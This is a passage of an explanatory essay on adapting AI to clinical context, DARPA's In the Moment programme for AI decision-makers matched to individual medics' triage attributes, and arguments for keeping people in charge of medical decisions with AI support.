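- *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on labelled examples of the new task. Somebody has to collect those examples, which are scarce for rare diseases, and the extra training can make the model worse at other things. Privacy concerns often stop hospitals from passing a model trained on their patients to the next hospital for more training.
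- *Prompting* means describing the situation in the request. This leaves the work to the user, and the results depend on her knowledge and how much time she has. The doctor treating the man with chest pain can't spend ten minutes improving a prompt, and if she forgets to mention his back, the model won't know about it.
- *Retrieval* means searching a database for relevant documents and giving them to the model. It fails when the database has nothing suitable, which is more likely for patients from poor regions or those who speak less common languages.

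A model may still give a wrong answer after being given the right document. In *HealthContradict*, a test of how models handle conflicting medical information, the small model Llama-3.1-8B kept a wrong answer 66.5% of the time after receiving correct information, compared with 38.3% for a version with medical training. Larger and newer models may be better at correcting their answers, but they can also be too willing to change them, as the experiments with false guidelines showed.

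The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is *context switching*, in which a model adjusts its reasoning while in use, without retraining. They stress that the model would apply knowledge it already has rather than acquire more. A generative model, which produces text or images, would fit its output to the reader and the setting. It might write one summary of a case for a specialist, another for an insurer and a third for a patient who finds medical language difficult.

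A multimodal model, which combines several kinds of data, would rely on different data for different patients. It might classify a tumour from microscope slides when they are available, and from blood tests and clinical notes when there are no slides. It should also be able to combine data types that did not appear together in its training data, such as heart tracings and genetic variants. To do this, it would have to estimate which data are most informative for each patient and how uncertain each source is.

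In an agent system, a supervising program would choose specialized agents to suit the task and the user. One might extract the patient's history, another interpret the laboratory results and a third write the summary. The agents need not be flexible, because the system adapts by choosing between them. Li and colleagues admit that such systems can fail when one component passes work to another. They also discuss models trained to reason in steps, which could reorder those steps when a new symptom appears or when the task changes from diagnosis to treatment.

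All this would need different data, including records from many regions, conversations between patients and staff, and a large library of prompts showing how a good answer changes with the specialty. The models would have to detect changes in context without being told. Evaluators would need tests with combinations of data new to the model, and measures that local experts helped choose. Li and colleagues suggest counting how often a system refers patients to the right specialist and how often those patients then attend.

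Li and colleagues propose context switching but built no system that does it and ran no experiment. Their idea is also hard to test, because they count prompting as an early form of context switching, so almost any improvement in how a model uses its input could count as support. A model could switch contexts "without retraining" only after it had learned from varied cases how to switch. Their complaint that current models recall facts but typically don't reason was already doubtful in 2025 and is now out of date.

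### Attempts at adapting during use

*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial so far, from a Munich hospital. The team built an agent that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose treatment can produce hundreds of documents over many years. They gave it 42 sets of written instructions for different types of clinical question, and it picked the relevant ones for each question.

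The agent matched the experts' agreed answer on 80.1% of 469 questions. The same model reached about 76% when it searched the records repeatedly without the library, or when it received the full record at once. The benefit came mostly from having experts' methods written down. Choosing which instructions to use, the part most like context switching, contributed very little, since giving the system all 42 sets every time changed the result by less than one percentage point. The agent's step-by-step way of working helped with the longest records, where it scored 10.3 points higher than repeated search with the same library, although only ten patients had records that long.

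Moll and colleagues also tested the agent, unchanged, on 20 patients from a critical-care database whose records were kept differently and in another language. It scored 84.9%, compared with 74% to 79% for the systems without the library. Li and colleagues have this kind of move between contexts in mind, but 20 patients are too few to show that the agent was better than the other systems.

Other agent systems have gained less. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports that an agent built on the older model Llama-4 solved 27.5% of a set of cases with images, compared with 25% for Llama-4 alone, and used far more computation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, finds early signs that clinical agents can do useful work when people tightly specify their goals and tools. Such work falls well short of recognizing an unfamiliar situation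 and adapting to it unaided.

The Munich agent's errors were also more often clinically significant than the initial disagreements between expert doctors. The agent was wrong on 12.2% of the questions and the experts disagreed on 13.6%, but 33 of the agent's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements.

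## In the Moment: an AI decision-maker matched to a particular person

The Munich researchers could count their agent's errors because experts had settled on an answer to each question. DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022 to deal with decisions that have no such answer, such as which patient gets the scanner first. The program's researchers build systems that decide as a particular trusted person would, then test whether people are willing to leave decisions to those systems.

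### Trust without a right answer

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), proposed basing trust in a system on its similarity to a particular person, since nobody can score its accuracy on difficult decisions. For example, a surgeon who runs a field hospital might trust a system that weighs risk, rules and competing patients as she does, even though nobody can show that her way is correct.

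DARPA took its definition of trust from management research, where it means being willing to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The programme measures trust by asking whether a person would hand over the decision. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to a system that can be matched to them. A survey in *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives this some outside support, since many users found it "essential" for an AI to reason as they do when its rationale matters to them. However, survey answers may not predict what people would do in a field hospital.

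The method borrows an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies on a scan, so researchers check whether software draws its outline within the range of the experts' outlines. DARPA wanted to check in the same way whether a system's choices fall within the range of choices that trusted people make. But while the experts' outlines probably cluster around the organ's real edge, medics' priorities needn't cluster around anything correct, so a system could decide like a respected professional and still be wrong.

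DARPA also wanted systems that people could readjust, because a commander's intent changes from one operation to the next. A carmaker, by contrast, can build one fixed attitude to risk into a self-driving car because the rules of the road rarely change.

In the Moment aimed from the start to replace human judgement. In its call for proposals, DARPA sought systems that could take "human-off-the-loop" responsibility and ruled out any that needed a person to help with the difficult decisions. It suggested that soldiers with little medical training might carry a system modelled on a group of experienced triage specialists, and that the commander of a combat support hospital might have one tuned to her alone. The army would probably hold the commander responsible for the system's decisions, so DARPA thought the system would have to match her very closely before she would use it unsupervised. In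 DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek said he also expected the research to support semi-automated systems that a person can override.

### Measuring how a person decides

A *decision-maker attribute* is a measurable tendency, such as risk aversion, that affects how someone makes difficult decisions. DARPA distinguishes attributes from competence. For example, two medics may be equally good at stopping bleeding and still disagree about who should get the last unit of blood. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology worked on measuring attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research built the decision-making systems, and CACI ran the evaluation.

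In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) drew six attributes from interviews with triage experts and from earlier psychology research. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios with several plausible answers and labelled each answer as showing a high or low level of an attribute.

| Attribute | What a person with a high level tends to do | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
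| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules, even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats patients alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers the option with the narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injury | 12 |
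| Utilitarianism | Seeks the greatest total benefit, even if some patients get no care | 21 |

In the invented hospital, a doctor who gives high priority to continuing care would send the man with chest pain to the scanner, because she has already begun treating him. A more utilitarian colleague might instead send the woman with the possible stroke, if she would benefit more from an early scan. Some attributes also conflict by definition. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, rules out favouring a patient for past behaviour, which moral desert requires.

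Later experiments used different attributes, and in 2025 DARPA said there was no standard set. That is reasonable for a research programme, but so far "deciding as you would" has meant matching you on the one to four tendencies that a particular experiment measured.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how Soar Technology measures a profile. A medic reads a series of scenarios with several casualties and chooses what to do in each. One attribute is the weight she gives to saving as many lives as possible. To measure it, the researchers might ask her to choose between several patients with moderate injuries and one who is close to death. Her answers will vary, so they describe her with a probability distribution instead of a single score. They estimate the distribution by placing a small hump at the score of each answer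 and adding the humps together, a method called kernel density estimation.

The same questions produce a distribution for the AI system, and the researchers compare the two using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*), it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*), the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over all possible answers, measures how poorly *M* describes answers that follow *P*. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic picks the option that saves more people in 8 scenarios out of 10. A system that does so in 5 has a divergence of 0.07 from her, and one that does so in 2 has a divergence of 0.28.

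This score compares overall patterns, so it can hide disagreement about particular cases. A system that, like the medic, picked the option that saves more people in 8 scenarios out of 10 would get a perfect score. But if its two exceptions were both different from the medic's, the system and the medic would disagree in four of the ten scenarios.

Another weakness is the small number of questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they had to work with far fewer. They also assume that attributes stay the same when behaviour changes. If a medic who cares most about the number of lives saved turned to the worst-injured patient once enough others were safe, Cohn and colleagues would count this as the same attribute in a new situation. They may well be right, but a profile predicts less when its attributes are compatible with more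 kinds of behaviour.

Researchers therefore need to check profiles against behaviour outside the questionnaire. CACI's evaluators did this in virtual reality, where medics could move around a scene and choose what to do. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's results, reports that the written assessment predicted the order in which people treated casualties, how they tagged them, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. The slides give no effect sizes, so a profile might predict most of what a medic does in the simulation or only a little of it.

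### Steering a model towards a profile

The *alignment target* is the set of attribute values that an AI decision-maker is told to match. Hu and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to put the target in the prompt. They gave a language model a definition of an attribute and a description of how a person with a high or low level of it behaves, then asked for a decision.

They then added a method called weighted self-consistency. For a target of high fairness, the model answers each scenario five times with the high-fairness prompt and five times with the low-fairness prompt. Each answer in the first set adds a vote to the chosen option, and each answer in the second set takes one away. Suppose the model picks option A three times out of five when told to be fair and all five times when told to be unfair. A simple majority of the high-fairness answers would select A, but the weighted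 vote gives A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so the system selects B. Subtracting the low-fairness votes corrects for the model's general preference for A and keeps the part of its behaviour that responds to the instruction.

Hu and colleagues scored each model on high and low targets and combined the two results into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if the model does badly on either. Llama 2 13B scored 43.8 without a target, 74.7 with the prompt alone and 84.3 with the weighted vote. Falcon-7B improved only from 41.3 to 42.4. These are small models from 2023, and the scenarios were fairly easy because their writers meant the labels to be obvious to people. The result shows that a language model could follow a description of an attitude, but reproducing an actual medic's decisions is harder.

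A bigger model didn't necessarily follow the description better. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) used prompts without the weighted vote on scenarios from the same dataset. Llama-3.3-70B chose the option that fitted the target 74.1% of the time, and a Mistral model with a tenth as many parameters did so 75.0% of the time.

*Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* describes another approach, the Parallax team's system based on case-based reasoning. Cohn and colleagues explain that the system looks up earlier decisions that resemble the present one in both the medical details and the decision-maker's profile, and adapts them.

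Kitware's later method, *comparative regression*, no longer lets the language model make the decision. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the model score every available option on every attribute, from 0 to 1. The model sees all the options at once, along with five similar scenarios that people have already scored, and has to write its reasoning before each score. A short calculation then selects the option whose scores are nearest to the target. If *s* is an option's score on an attribute and *t* is the target value, the distance is

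*d* = √[(*s*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *t*₂)² + …].

Suppose a medic's target is 0.9 for moral desert and 0.3 for utilitarianism. Option A, treating an injured rescuer first, scores 0.8 and 0.2. Option B, treating two other casualties who are more likely to survive, scores 0.1 and 0.9.

| Target (moral desert, utilitarianism) | Distance to A (0.8, 0.2) | Distance to B (0.1, 0.9) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
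| First medic (0.9, 0.3) | √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 | √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 | A |
| Second medic (0.2, 0.9) | √(0.6² + 0.7²) = 0.92 | √(0.1² + 0²) = 0.1 | B |

The options are the same in both rows. The model scores them once, and those scores work for any target, whereas the prompting method needs a new prompt for each one. Anyone who disagrees with a choice can also check whether it came from the model's scores or from the target.

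Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers, where it outperformed the prompting method. Neither dataset involves triage, but Kitware used the same approach for In the Moment.

The distance formula penalizes overshooting a target as much as falling short of it, so a medic with a target of 0.5 for utilitarianism is as far from an option that scores 1 as from one that scores 0. The formula also doesn't account for whether the treatment works. If someone added a medically useless option that scored exactly 0.9 and 0.3, the system would choose it for the first medic. The method depends on someone removing the bad options first, which is a large part of the job in a real emergency.

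More recent models can follow stated priorities, but not always fully. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 1,248 versions of emergency triage cases and compared each model's decisions with its own estimates of risk. For example, a model that escalates a patient's care whenever it puts the chance of serious illness above 10% treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. When not told what to prioritize, the models differed considerably in how much weight they gave to safety, and clinicians could not easily anticipate their priorities. When given other priorities, all the Claude models shifted their decisions in the right direction, but generally not far enough.

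This is also an argument for In the Moment's approach. A system that is not matched to a particular person still makes decisions that reflect certain priorities, and a hospital that buys it may not know what those priorities are.

### Whether people delegate to a system that decides as they do

In a trial run with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between how well a system matched a person and how much that person trusted it. They thought that roughly 12 questions per attribute were too few, and that the scenarios had not made the trade-offs clear enough. A later study added a standard score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. The match then predicted trust for one attribute, the weight given to saving as many lives as possible, but did not reliably predict it for the other, the weight given to patients' quality of life after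 treatment.

Cohn and colleagues then developed a new way of scoring profiles, applied it to the same data and found the link for both attributes. The new scoring may be better, but they developed it after seeing the old one fail, so the second result needs to be confirmed with new participants.

McVay and colleagues provide the main evidence. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

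- how far a person favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- how far she favours patients from her own unit
- how much weight she gives to her own safety
- whether she searches for more casualties or stays with those she is treating

For each participant, the researchers selected the targets that matched her best and worst. She then saw decisions by a matched system, a mismatched system and a baseline system with no target, and rated how much she trusted each decision-maker.

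People tended to trust a system more when it matched them more closely. The correlation was weak, at 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Squaring these figures suggests that the match accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA's original goals were 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second, on a slightly different measure of correlation.

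Participants also had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, and they chose the matched one 85% of the time, which equals DARPA's goal for the second phase. This is compatible with the earlier result, because even a small preference can produce a large majority in a forced choice. If a medic rates her trust in one system at 3.2 out of 5 and in the other at 3.1, she will choose the first every time.

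The medics behind the 85% figure were choosing between two AI systems, so it doesn't show how many would let an AI decide rather than keep the decision themselves. DARPA's 2022 plan also included a comparison with an experienced human's decisions, which would be more relevant to replacing human judgement, but McVay and colleagues report comparisons only between AI systems.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, supports the same conclusion for the triage of critical casualties. The effect is probably real, but it is less clear how much it would matter outside an experiment, partly because Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were rating a person or a machine. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the match, but it removes the effect of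 knowing that the decision-maker is a machine, which could matter more. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and war. A medic who likes a set of anonymous decisions might stop trusting them if she learned that software made them.

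### Cyber defence and several attributes at once

DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties in the second phase. When that phase began in April 2025, it also covered cyber defence. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes decisions that trade off confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard aims of computer security. For example, a defender who suspects that an intruder has reached a server can disconnect it, which protects the data but cuts off everyone who relies on it. Kitware is testing autonomous agents on such problems in simulated networks.

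Cyber defence seems a natural place for delegation. Smith and colleagues argue that systems need to act alone where decisions take seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. But cyber defence fits the programme's premise less well than triage does, because experts may disagree about whether to disconnect a server but can often find out afterwards whether there was an intruder. When part of a decision can be checked, the network's owner will care about a system's error rate at least as much as its attitude to risk.

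The second phase also requires systems to match people on several attributes at once, which is difficult because not every attribute matters in every case. Suppose a medic's target is 0.9 for moral desert and 0.1 for personal safety, and nobody at the scene is in danger. Option A scores 0.8 for moral desert and option B scores 0.4. The model has to score both options for safety too, and produces a meaningless 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The distances from the target are then 0.81 for A and 0.51 for B, so the system chooses B because of an irrelevant attribute. Without the safety scores, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.5, and it would choose A. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says the company's algorithms now predict how relevant each attribute is. To predict this correctly, the system has to interpret the decision context, so it still has to work out which facts matter.

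*Activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its instructions, has a different problem with multiple values. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) examines this problem. When several changes operate together, a change meant for one value also affects the others. Comparative regression avoids this particular problem because it uses the target only after the model has finished scoring.

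McVay and colleagues report that matched systems came closer than the baseline to four-attribute profiles taken from real participants, and that the advantage held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. DARPA's *In the Moment*, the current programme page, now describes the research as about "super intelligence" and adds the goal of a theory that predicts when people will delegate in any field. The experiments so far are a long way from either, because they have used ordinary language models and narrow questions.

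Kitware describes the second phase as enabling delegation with no human in the loop, but also writes that its AI supports human judgement "rather than overriding it". A system that decides alone replaces human judgement, however closely it matches someone. Kitware's description is still partly right, because the person's judgement enters the process beforehand, as a profile. In this respect the hospital commander would be like Baum and Laux's driver, who sets the thresholds of an automatic brake in advance. But a braking threshold is a number the driver can understand, while a profile is a researcher's estimate of what the commander would do in situations she hasn't seen.

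### Agreement, good decisions and fairness

A match might make people more willing to delegate, but that would justify delegation only if the match were also a sign that the system decides well.

Agreement can be such a sign. If a doctor is right about a yes-or-no question with probability *q*, and a system is right with probability *p* independently of her, then the chance that they are right when they agree is

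*pq* ÷ [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

If a doctor is right 80% of the time about whether a patient has a torn aorta, and an AI system is right 70% of the time, they are right about 90% of the time when they agree. She therefore has good reason to trust the system more when it agrees with her. But the 90% figure holds only if the two reach their answers independently, and a system tuned to copy her does not. A perfect copy would always agree with her and would still be right only 80% of the time.

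The formula also shows that agreement with someone who is guessing is no evidence that the system is right. If *q* is 0.5, the system's chance of being right stays at 70% whether or not the two agree. People may trust it more anyway. In a pilot study, Smith and colleagues showed 263 civilians with no medical or triage training AI triage decisions that either matched or contradicted their own. A match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. These participants had little basis for judging triage decisions, so at least some of the extra trust must have come from agreement alone.

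Explanations may not correct this. In the same study, explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the system. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer her decisions, especially if they are plausible but inaccurate. Someone who wanted medics to accept a poor system could use In the Moment's methods to make the system feel familiar.

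A defender of the programme could answer that this criticism assumes a right answer, when DARPA restricts the programme to decisions that don't have one. If two good doctors would disagree about the scanner queue, it makes no sense to call a system wrong for matching one of them. The doctor who has to answer for the decision can reasonably want it to reflect her priorities rather than ones produced by an unknown training process. This is a good answer when the disagreement is only about priorities, but real cases rarely are. The order of the scanner queue also depends partly on how likely the man is to have a torn aorta, and a system could match the doctor's priorities exactly and still get that probability badly wrong.

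DARPA acknowledges in its call that trust also depends on competence, but the experiments vary only how closely the AI matches the person. In Herrmann and colleagues' account of rational delegation, a system's accuracy and its *reach* (the actions available to it) matter as well as its values. A close match on values could not make up for frequent misdiagnoses.

Fairness to the patient is a separate problem. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, injuring the thief more seriously. Without a target, the system treats the thief first because of his injuries. When it is matched to a high level of moral desert, it treats the other person first and explains that he has more "moral merit". A medic who thinks the same way might well trust the matched system more. The thief would have good reason to object, and many medical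 codes would support him, but a score that compares the system only with the medic doesn't take his objection into account.

One of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues tested is the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit. A system that accurately matched a medic with a strong tendency to do this would leave patients from other units waiting, yet it would score well on the programme's measures. McVay and colleagues also suggest that the technology could represent a patient's own priorities in medical decisions, but a matching score can't determine whose values should count.

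*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) found a similar difficulty when testing whether language models weigh factors the way an organization did in its past decisions. For European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial, models whose weighting was closer to the court's tended to predict its decisions much better (a correlation of 0.85). For consumer credit, the models resisted giving legally protected characteristics the weight the lender had given them. Weller and Barkett point out that a closer match isn't always desirable there, because the lender's past decisions may have been discriminatory.

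Other people can see and change explicit attributes, which is an advantage over an ordinary medic's unspoken preferences. An army that objected to favouritism could set that value to zero in every system it used, but it has no comparable way to adjust its medics. It could also spread a bias the same way. A medic who favours her own unit affects only the patients she treats, and colleagues with other priorities partly offset her bias. In DARPA's example of a system modelled on a few chosen experts and used across the whole force, every casualty's treatment would depend on those few people's preferences.

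## The case for people deciding with AI support

In the Moment would put a commander's priorities into a machine before any casualties arrive. People who want AI to stay in a supporting role think this isn't enough, because they want a person to consider each case when it comes up.

In medicine, the main defenders of this position are doctors' associations, which have an interest in the outcome because an autonomous system would take over their members' work. Their arguments can still be good, and philosophers and lawyers with no stake in doctors' jobs have developed several of them further.

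### What the professional bodies say

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to emphasize that software should add to a doctor's thinking. The term has spread to the World Medical Association's *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* (2025) and the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), which six US organizations issued jointly. In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an "assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

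The AMA's existing rules are more detailed. Tyroch (2026) reprints them in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, below a proposal for stricter ones. Under the existing rules, a qualified human, defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, should be able to intervene in a medical decision or override the AI "with few exceptions". The more harm a decision could do, the earlier the physician should apply their judgement. For a drug as dangerous as the blood thinner, that presumably means before the system prepares an order.

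The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), it holds that AI should "respect and promote — not replace — physician-independent clinical judgment". epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the ACP would allow autonomous AI rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can always be brought in. The AMA's delegates also set conditions for autonomous tools, which include auditable evidence of safety and use at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, 2026).

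Neither body's argument depends on doctors diagnosing better than AI. A framework that the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 accepts that technology will change individual tasks, but holds that doctors will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. Owens reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the *JAMA* case for autonomous AI by denying that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. This makes the position hard to refute with diagnosis scores, but leaves it unclear what evidence would count against it.

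The AMA has since said, in its October framework for AI agents, that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). Enough evidence might therefore justify giving a system more authority than the AMA now allows. The professional bodies' position thus mixes claims about today's systems with claims about any system, and the arguments for it need to be considered separately.

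### Knowing the patient

Whyte says patients deserve a physician "who understands their individual needs". The argument assumes that a good decision depends on information the system lacks, and that a person can get this information and will use it well. Private information about symptoms is one example, though the doctor's advantage in obtaining it shrinks as systems collect more data.

Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the ACP's view that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with the patient. Suppose a woman with kidney failure agreed to dialysis last year and now refuses it. A doctor who has treated her for ten years may be able to tell whether she has thought this through or is having a bad week. The physician Philip Bernard warns in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician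 Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that replacing doctors' decisions with autonomous agents would lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship".

But many patients have no such relationship to lose. The emergency doctor met the man with chest pain ten minutes ago, and a system that had kept all his earlier conversations might have better information about his wishes than she does. The argument is much more convincing for a family doctor or cancer specialist than for an emergency doctor.

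### Someone to answer for the decision

Suppose the system orders the blood thinner, the man's aorta is torn, and he dies. His wife wants to know who is responsible.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But when a machine keeps learning from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*.

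In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not have predicted the attack, the commander who sent the weapon did not choose that target, and punishing the machine would make no sense because it can't suffer.

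One argument for having people make medical decisions is that someone should be accountable when a decision kills a patient. On this view, people can fairly be held accountable only for what they could foresee and control, and nobody could foresee or control a decision that a learning system made alone.

One reply is that a hospital can foresee a system's errors without predicting each one. A hospital that knows its system misses one torn aorta in ten and uses it anyway has accepted those deaths, roughly as it accepts deaths from employing too few nurses. Courts can make the hospital pay, and insurers can spread the cost. The United States already uses a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines, without requiring them to prove negligence. The AMA itself wants developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance.

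Insurance would pay the man's widow, but it wouldn't give her a person who can explain the decision, admit a mistake and perhaps lose a licence over it. Defenders of human decisions think she is owed this too. That is reasonable to want, though a hospital's chief executive could provide some of it by answering for the choice to use the system.

A harder objection is that putting a person in charge on paper may only provide someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, although she had little control over the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots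 with little practice at flying by hand at that height lost control. Much of the blame fell on them, and Elish argues that this hid automation's part in the crash.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture. People whose job is to watch a machine work are also likely to become inattentive.

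The doctor who clicks through thirty-one prepared orders is in a similar position. Her name is on the order for the blood thinner, but she hardly decided to give it. The argument from responsibility therefore supports human decisions only where the person has the time, information and authority to decide differently. To meet this standard, a hospital would have to give its doctors fewer cases, which would lose some of the savings that made AI attractive.

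AMA policy partly protects doctors from this kind of blame by holding that they should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality. This seems fair to the doctor, but if she follows a bad recommendation in good faith and the law excuses her, the widow may again have no one to hold responsible. The AMA's explicit demand that developers insure themselves covers only autonomous systems, although a more general clause would put liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Owens found in August 2026 that liability for AI errors remained largely unaddressed.

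### Being heard

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge serious decisions made about them. This matters in health insurance, where insurers increasingly use AI to refuse payment for treatment. Whyte complains that unexplained refusals leave patients and physicians "in the dark". Patients can't dispute a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. The AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical reasoning, the evidence and the version history of any tool behind a refusal.

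A person doesn't have to make the original decision for it to be explained and appealed. An insurer could let an AI system decide, disclose the system's reasons, and have a doctor hear appeals. Similarly, under AMA policy on medical care, patients should be able to ask a licensed clinician for an additional review.

Some scholars go further and defend a right to a human decision. Yuval Shany (2023) argues for adding one to international human rights law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle stand trial under the same law, and knowing this should affect how she uses her power. An AI system can never be a defendant, so on this view its sentences would lack this reciprocity even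 if they were better than a judge's.

One argument for leaving these decisions to people is that whoever judges others should be liable to face the same judgement. This condition is hard to meet in practice. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face a bail hearing like the ones she conducts. Medicine meets the condition better, because every doctor will probably be a patient one day, but a doctor who diagnoses chest pain isn't passing judgement on anyone. The argument applies most clearly to courts, because they do pass judgement on people.

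In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq found the case for such a right weak. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. One difficulty is that people often don't explain their decisions either. Juries in the United States usually give no reasons for a verdict, and a bail hearing may last only a few minutes. Even when people explain themselves, they may be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned the position.

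Defenders can reply that being heard has value even when it doesn't improve the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

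This shows that people care about more than influence. It also shows that they can feel fairly treated by a procedure that ignores them, and a polite chatbot might produce the same feeling. A language model might be an adequate listener if the listener only needs to be able to change its answer for good reasons, and it would have more time to listen than most judges. But if the listener must be human, no improvement in the model will help.

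### The same mistake everywhere

Different doctors make different mistakes, so a patient who gets a bad answer at one hospital may get a better one at the next. If both hospitals use the same AI system, she will probably get the same bad answer at both.

Suppose each doctor misses 20% of torn aortas and an AI system misses only 10%. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, two of them will both miss a tear in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). Two copies of the system with the same information will both miss it in 10%. So although the system misses half as many tears as one doctor, a patient who can get a second opinion is better off with two doctors.

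Doctors' mistakes aren't independent, though, because some tears are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose a fifth of tears are like this, and each doctor misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each doctor still misses 20% overall, but two doctors now both miss 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13% of tears.

| Who examines the patient | One examination misses the tear | Both examinations miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
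| Two doctors with independent mistakes | 20% | 4% |
| Two doctors who find the same tears hard | 20% | 13% |
| The same AI system twice | 10% | 10% |

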